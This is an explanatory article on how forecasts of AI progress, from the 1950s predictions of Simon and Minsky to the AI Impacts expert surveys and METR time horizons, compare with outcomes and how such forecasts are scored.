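# Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened: experts, the public, and the gap between hype and capability

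## What a forecast of AI progress is and how it is scored

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, how widely people will use them, or how much they will change work and the economy. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s. Company heads, economists, professional forecasters and the general public now make them too, and governments and investors plan around them. Many of the forecast dates have passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened.

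A forecast, in the strict sense, is a statement about a future event or quantity that is definite enough for someone to check later. Many predictions don't meet this standard. "AI will transform medicine", for example, has no date and no test, so nobody can show it to be wrong. Expectations run *ahead* when people predict more progress than occurs by the forecast date, and *behind* when they predict less. Progress here means realised capability, which is what AI systems have done in tests up to that date. Hype means public claims that go beyond the evidence available when the speaker makes them, whether or not they come true. An honest forecast can therefore be badly wrong without being hype.

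### Four different targets

The term "AI progress" covers at least four things that people forecast. The first is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The second is the length of task that an AI system can finish. The third is how much people use AI, which forecasters often track through the revenue of AI companies. The fourth is the effect of AI on jobs and economic output.

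A capability can exist years before it is deployed or affects society. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate these three stages in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. The spread of a capability into ordinary use, called diffusion, can be slow. American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Diffusion can also be quick. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, though gaining users does not necessarily mean raising output.

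A survey by the website AI Digest shows how one group can err in both directions at once. The figures come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The 421 participants, mostly early-career people who expected fast progress, gave forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional hacking competitions, was 62%. The best system reached 82%. They expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. But they also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest figures had reasoned that AI would hit the job market and alarm the public. So the group was behind on capability and revenue and ahead on the social effect. (Public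 concern is an imperfect stand-in for jobs. Nobody asked the group for an employment figure.)

### Measuring the length of a task

The second target needs more explanation, because people misread it so often. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in March 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is the length at which it passes 50%, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t* is

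p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls off. The length *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is always shorter: with *b* = 1 it is a quarter of *h*.

The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. Such a horizon does not mean that a system can do a day of anyone's job, because METR's tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, a program can grade them, and the human comparison is with a newcomer who lacks a regular employee's background. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

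### Names for human-level AI

A *timeline* is a forecast of the date by which AI reaches a stated level, and the date depends heavily on which level is chosen. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used two. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both concern feasibility, not adoption, and machines that met the HLMI definition would seem to allow full automation almost at once. Yet in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Because the two targets are so similar, the 69-year difference must come largely from how people respond to the wording.

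Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined even more loosely. It usually means AI that matches or beats people across most intellectual work, but OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and other definitions require the AI to choose its own goals or to automate AI research. Forecasting websites have to pick criteria that someone can verify, and these tend to be narrower and easier to meet. As Sarma and colleagues argue, this probably makes those websites' dates earlier than the surveys'.

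An *aggregate forecast* combines many people's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, the value with half the answers above it and half below. AI Impacts instead fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average passed 50%. Some contests also recruit *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on general questions, mostly about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists in AI, nuclear war and other risks.

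*Resolution* means deciding how a question turned out, using rules fixed beforehand. This is easy when a public body publishes the number. One question in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* was about the average American petrol price in April 2026, and official energy statistics gave the answer, $4.103 a gallon. AI questions are harder to resolve. One question in the AI Digest survey was whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' powers of persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category, so the question could not be resolved.

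### Medians, intervals and single misses

A median alone doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 and her 80th about 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026). She therefore put a 60% chance on the range from about 15 to 40 hours, and a 20% chance on each side of it. When forecasts from several people are combined, a wide spread may mean that each person is unsure or that confident people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that individual uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the variation on its panel.

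By November the best systems could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That is near the top of Cotra's range, at a level she had thought about 20% likely to be exceeded, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks by then. This outcome doesn't refute her forecast, because events that a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen about one time in five.

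A single missed forecast is some evidence about the forecaster. If one person gave an event a 70% chance, another gave it 10%, and it happened, the result favours the first person's view of the world by seven to one. That is a reason to trust the first person somewhat more, but it is far from proof. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, which is why the "again" in Cotra's title is worrying, but only if the misses are independent. If five forecasts miss in the same month because of one surprising model, that is closer to one miss than to five.

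### The Brier score and calibration

To judge a whole record, forecasters commonly use the Brier score. For each yes-or-no question, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. For example, if the question is whether an AI system will pass a certain exam by June, and one does, a forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, while one who said 10% scores 0.81. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25 and requires no knowledge, so a forecaster whose average score is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% each time.

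Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can expect their best (lowest) score when they state the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who states *p* has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event and is much larger for toss-ups than for near-certainties. Brier scores from two different sets of questions are therefore weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

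In the AI Digest survey, the median participant gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. By Epoch AI's count, all three ratings went up. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If only the weapons forecast had been changed, to 50%, the average would have been 0.18, but three questions are far too few to judge the group's forecasting skill.

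The score depends on two separate skills. The first is *calibration*. Of the events a well-calibrated person rates at 70%, about 70% happen, and the same holds for other probabilities. The second is telling likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose there are 100 questions, half of which turn out to be yes. Ann answers 50% to all of them. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ben says 90% on fifty questions, of which 45 turn out to be yes, and 10% on the other fifty, of which five do. He is just as well calibrated and scores 0.09. Carla sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 60% and 40%. She scores 0.18 because her probabilities are too close to 50%. A reader who knew Carla's record could adjust her probabilities to match Ben's, but couldn't do the same with Ann's.

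### Errors in level and errors in time

For forecasts of quantities, the size of an error depends on the units. A *level error* is the gap on the scale itself, such as points on a test or dollars. A *time error* is how many months too early or too late the forecast was. Here are the AI Digest medians both ways:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Level error | Time error at 2025's pace |
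|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | about 5 months too late |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | $14.4 billion too low | about 5 months too late |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 1.4 points too high | roughly 6 to 8 years too early |

The time errors are rough because they assume that the score and public concern rose in a straight line and that revenue, which multiplied by about 4.8 during the year, grew at a steady percentage rate. Even so, measuring the errors in time reverses their ranking. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, but the companies had probably passed the forecast $16 billion around the end of July. The forecast for public concern missed by only a small number of percentage points, but at the pace of 2025 concern would not reach the forecast 2% until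 the early 2030s.

A further weakness of levels is that a higher benchmark score usually means a better system, but not by any known amount, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues. Time horizons have a similar problem, even though their unit is human hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The horizons themselves are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. At one doubling every 3.6 months,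 a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress.

Time errors have a different limitation because they keep growing until the event happens. Before then, we can state only the minimum error.

### What AI can do in December 2026

According to Faisal, who cites The Information, the best AI systems now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR published its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* estimates that the best AI systems are about as accurate as the median forecast of a group of superforecasters on a running test of forecasting questions. AI systems are weaker where success is hard to check. METR had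 models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models' work had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The shortfall is clearer on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that benchmarks imply AI can handle with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

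## Predictions of human-level machines from the 1950s to 2013

AI's reputation for over-promising comes largely from a handful of statements its founders made between 1957 and 1970. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether to discount current forecasts because of past hype. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how bold the best-known predictions were.

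### Four predictions with a ten-year deadline

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, another pioneer of AI. The speech, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), contained four predictions for the next ten years, none of which came true in that time.

Simon and Newell's most famous prediction was that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. In 1968 the strongest programs still played below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about forty years after the prediction. Many early researchers also believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

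They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. When this came true depends on what counts as important and whether the computer has to come up with the theorem as well as prove it. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open for about sixty years. But a mathematician had posed the problem, so the program supplied only the proof.

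Simon and Newell predicted that critics would accept music composed by a computer as having "considerable aesthetic value". They didn't say which critics, or how many, so it is unclear when this came true. In the 1990s some listeners took pieces by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, so by a generous standard the prediction might count as thirty years late. The last of their four predictions was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. Computer models did become common in the study of thinking, but psychologists still state most of their theories in words.

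### Simon, Good and Minsky on general intelligence

Simon also famously claimed that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the claim to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. Simon was describing what would be technically possible, and in the same passage he expected people to remain the better economic choice for rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. His prediction therefore fell short of HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. He was still wrong, because no machine in 1980 could do more than a small fraction of human work at any price.

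In 1962, the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. By 1970, his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years, a range that ended in 2004. His predicted date had slipped by sixteen years in eight years.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that period ended in the 1990s. In a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and there are good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he described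 a Stanford robot as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. One of the robot's researchers said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The quotation shouldn't count as a forecast by Minsky, although it is often the first one people cite.

Other scientists of the time were more careful. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an estimate that machines would not do much militarily useful thinking on their own until 1980. That left about fifteen years in which people and computers would work best as partners, though he added that the figure "may be 10 or 500". Most early AI papers gave no dates. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so the surviving predictions probably make the field look more optimistic than it was.

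### The Lighthill report and Michie's poll

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded university research in Britain, was worried that AI was not producing the results expected of it. It asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who did not work in AI, to assess the field. He spent two months on his survey, and the Council published it with comments by other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

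Lighthill found respectable work in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain and mind, though less than researchers in those areas had hoped. He was much harsher on attempts to build general-purpose robots, which were supposed to join the two areas into one science. His main technical explanation was the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 100,000 possible sequences to consider after five steps and ten billion after ten. Methods that worked on a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks therefore broke down on larger problems, unless programmers supplied a lot of human knowledge about each one. Even so, Lighthill was receiving letters from respected scientists who thought that human-level general intelligence was possible in the 1980s.

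His pessimism was also sometimes misplaced. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks and post offices were using machines to read handwriting. He gave no date, so this was not strictly a forecast, but a reader who took it as one would have been too pessimistic.

British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the Lighthill report, according to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025). Factors other than bad forecasts may have contributed. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Science Research Council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and that the main AI groups were pressing the Council for expensive American computers. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA, which supplied most federal money for AI, also cut back at about this time, when Congress was requiring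 it to favour military applications. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson nevertheless remembered 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes", because money for applications kept total funding up.

Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh and fought Lighthill's conclusions, published a poll in 1973 that complicates the story. As AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes it, the poll dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. It asked how long it would be before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the counts for the 63 who answered:

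| Years until adult human level | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this is a longer wait than in almost any survey since, although some people who chose fifty might have said 35 if that had been an option. Seventeen respondents had been proved wrong by 1992. The date chosen by another twenty passed in 2022 without a machine at the adult human level, but if one arrives by 2032, their forecast will have been off by a fifth or less. The 26 who said more than fifty years were right. The survey had more respondents than there are individual forecasters whose predictions survive from before 1980, and on the whole they weren't wildly optimistic.

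The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a predictor gave a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year. He used the midpoint of a range and, for a group, the median member's date. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unadjusted. He also labelled each predictor as an expert in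 a relevant field or a non-expert, such as a journalist.

The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Whichever year turns out to be right, many of the experts must be wrong by decades, and any who were sure of a date were probably overconfident. A follow-up by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases and also found that experts were generally overconfident.

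The predictions had one visible cluster, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%) placing human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that both groups were guessing in much the same way. That would not be surprising, because experts learn to judge well when they get quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had received any. Forecasting is also harder when progress needs a new idea and not just more work. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that needs a new idea. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle such problems.

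The comparison between experts and non-experts is weaker than it looks, because the samples are so small that the true shares could differ by twenty percentage points in either direction. Two groups can also predict similar waiting times without being equally accurate, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge.

### What the re-analysis changed

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how Katja Grace's research group later cleaned the collection. The group removed duplicates, survey results entered as single predictions, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. After a few additions, the collection had 65 predictions. The group also replaced Armstrong's coding rules, under which "within 100 years" could become a prediction of fifty years. It instead recorded the dates by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than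 not, or less likely than not. The median date moved from 2030 to 2037 for the "more likely" dates and 2033 for the "less likely" dates.

The median prediction in the collection put AI thirty years away, but all six predictions from before 1980 put it closer. The probability of that happening by chance is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. Predicted waits changed little after that, with similar distributions before and after 2000. They varied more with who made the prediction. Among predictions since 2000, researchers who worked specifically on general AI gave a median date of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers. Surveys also tended to produce dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

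The cleaned collection is still a narrow sample. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of it comes from the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

One popular explanation for bad forecasts is the *Maes-Garreau law*, which the writer Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007. It holds that people predict a wonderful future technology will arrive at the last moment when they could still live to see it. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the law held, older people would also predict shorter waits, but in the cleaned data the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law may still apply to technologies that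 could save the predictor's life, such as copying a mind into a computer. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist, reportedly saw the pattern in forecasts of that kind, but nobody kept her data. Many people do expect human-level AI within their lifetimes, but this is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because anyone under about sixty who predicts it in twenty years can expect to live that long.

### Why past failures don't settle later forecasts

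Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They found much the same spread of waiting times as in the full collection, and concluded that recent predictions probably shared the old errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that this is a selection error. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2012, six of the twelve predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of those failures but only a third of the full set. Because short predictions fail first, the failed ones should have shorter waiting times than the full set even if forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the two sets look the same, recent forecasters must have been choosing different waiting times from earlier ones.

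Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its date can be proved wrong only if it is too early. Nobody can yet identify the forecasts that are too late, so any list of failed forecasts will contain only optimistic ones, whichever error turns out to be more common. The early record is good evidence that people were too sure of their dates, but it can't show that every later forecast is too early.

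Repeatedly predicting that AI is twenty years away doesn't by itself prove that a forecaster's method is bad. If the chance of AI arriving were 3.4% every year, the median wait would be twenty years, and it would still be twenty years after a decade without success. The forecaster would, however, need a reason to believe that the chance is constant.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for dates and probabilities instead of relying on predictions people had chosen to publish (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is easier to meet than the definition in later surveys of researchers, which covers every task. They asked respondents to assume that no major disruption would halt science.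 The table gives each group's median year for three levels of probability.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
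| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom summarise their survey as giving human-level machines a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. The overall median of 2040 draws heavily on the general-intelligence conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies and attracted people who already wanted to build such machines. The 100 most-cited authors are closer to a sample of the field, but 71 of them did not answer. The medians also exclude anyone who ticked "never", as seven people did for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question.

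These answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 27 to 37 years ahead, somewhat further out than the cluster Armstrong and Sotala had found. They also gave a range of dates with different probabilities, which most of the famous early predictions lacked. The typical respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, and so a 90% chance of arriving later or never. Its absence in 2022 was therefore expected, and is very little evidence about whether 2040 is too early or too late.

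## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom had 170 replies from four very different groups. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts began a larger series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They surveyed a more clearly defined population, people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, and repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same wording. The answers can therefore be compared over time, although both the technology and most of the respondents changed.

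The first two rounds surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's main conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked, and offered $50 to everyone who took part. The dates in this table are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The 2016 response rate is from *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), a review by the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

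| Round | Replies | Response rate | Venues | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 6 | 2047 | 2116 |

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each person only some of the questions, chosen at random. In 2023, 1,714 people gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation.

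### How three numbers per person become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and fill in the number of years. The other half see the years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead, for HLMI) and fill in the probabilities. To combine the two kinds of answer, Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's probability that HLMI will be feasible by any given year. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and have two adjustable parameters. They then average the curves. If F_i(t) is person *i*'s probability for year *t*, the pooled forecast of *n* people is

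F(t) = (1/n) × Σ F_i(t)

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some bad fits in the 2023 data. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used curves that match all three points exactly, however, the pooled forecast hardly changed.

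The method of pooling the forecasts matters more. Suppose three people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040 at 2%, 5% and 80%. The mean is 29% and the median is 5%. In the survey data, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, so the pooled forecast looks more confident. The 50% dates for the two questions are much the same with either method. Adamczewski used the median in his own summary, but rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

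What moved the 50% date most was his decision to treat HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question and pool the answers with equal weight:

| Analysis of the 2023 data | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only, mean | 2051 | 2110 (2116 as published) | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

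The year 2843 results from averaging the respondents' forecasts. Most respondents were nearly certain of full automation by 2500, but a minority gave it such low probabilities that the mean stays below 80% for centuries.

A single date also hides how much the respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near certainty. The combined forecast of an even chance by 2116 falls between these two groups, and few individuals hold it. The narrow band around the average in the published charts shows how precisely a large sample estimates that average, but casual readers may mistake it for agreement among respondents.

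### Two framing effects

People give later dates when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year it reaches a given probability. In 2023, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the first group's forecasts reached 50% in 17 years (roughly 2040) and the second group's in 34 years (roughly 2057). Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight to produce the published date of 2047, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

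The effect varies by task. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared the two versions for ten short-term tasks in the 2016 round. The version that starts from a year gave a later forecast for five tasks, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is much larger. Forecasts for full automation, which concerns every occupation, were later than those for HLMI, which concerns every task, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. In their January 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues list some possible causes. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first given dates for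 automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They may also have pictured physical work more readily, or have forecast when automation would be adopted rather than when it would be feasible.

If respondents gave later dates for full automation because they were thinking about hard cases, the HLMI dates may be too early, since respondents gave those without considering such cases. Answers to a third question support the earlier dates instead. Grace and colleagues asked how much of the distance to human-level performance the respondent's own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But this figure is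 for a typical area, and neither HLMI nor full automation can arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. Writers can also confuse the definitions. Sarma and colleagues report the 69-year gap but describe HLMI using Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which covers only most professions.

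### The 13-year jump in one year

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next fourteen months. During those months, companies released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first Claude models, and two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely publicized. The new systems are the obvious explanation, but the survey doesn't show how much of the change was due to the systems themselves and how much to the attention they received.

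The shift seems to be real. The wider choice of venues didn't cause it, because the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar views to the whole sample. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the difference between the rounds was statistically significant among respondents whose question started from a probability (p = 0.0001). Even the framing that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, still less than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

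The thirteen-year shift in the 50% date overstates how much researchers changed their minds. The pooled curve is shallow around its midpoint, rising from 50% in 2047 to 80% only in 2110, so a moderate increase in people's probabilities moves the 50% date a long way. The date for a 10% chance moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. For the 32 short-term tasks in both rounds, the expected date moved one year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11.

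Changes in the forecast date for full automation are harder to connect with events. The date shifted later by 28 years between 2016 and 2022, even though AI was improving quickly, and then shifted earlier by 48 years. Much of that movement is probably noise, because few people had thought about the question.

### Scoring the short-term milestones

Nobody can yet check the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech and winning the World Series of Poker. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year.

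Rethink Priorities scored these forecasts in February 2023, in what it described as a quick blog post. The analyst took the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and gave each task the highest of those probabilities whose date had passed (or 10% if none had). He then judged from public evidence whether AI could do the task. He counted ten tasks as done, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine, so their sense of the overall pace was about right. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, up from 0.19 before readers persuaded him to change his ruling on two tasks. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to take two-thirds as long.

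The researchers were worse at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Someone who had given all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. AI had done four of the eight tasks that the researchers had rated at 50% or more, and six of the other 24. They showed some skill, but not much, although the analyst's rounding works against them. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics.

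Alexander graded the same 32 forecasts a few months later and at first judged that the researchers had got it "just right". By his count, AI had done six tasks earlier than the median date, and six others were late or overdue. Only one fell outside the researchers' 90% bounds. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. They had also predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander counted as exactly right. Rethink Priorities had judged in February that AI couldn't yet do this, so the results depend partly on who does the grading.

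He then looked at the 2022 survey, in which AI Impacts had repeated the questions. AI had achieved nine tasks earlier than the new median dates, and none on time or late. This count is limited as evidence against the forecasts, because his review came out in June 2023 and the earliest of the median dates was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too optimistic.

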